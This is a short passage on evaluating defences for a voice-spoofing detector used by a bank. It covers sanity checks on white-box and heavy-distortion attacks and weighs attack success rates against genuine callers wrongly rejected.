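White-box attacks, which use the detector's parameters, should do at least as well as attacks that don't, and an attack allowed to change the audio very heavily should defeat almost any detector. If either check fails, the evaluator should improve the attack before crediting the defence.

The comparison should also include the undefended detector, attacked with the same effort and limits. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 40% but doubles the share of genuine callers rejected, the bank can weigh the drop in successful attacks against the extra rejections. It should also test whether a stricter threshold on the original detector would stop as many attacks while rejecting fewer genuine callers.
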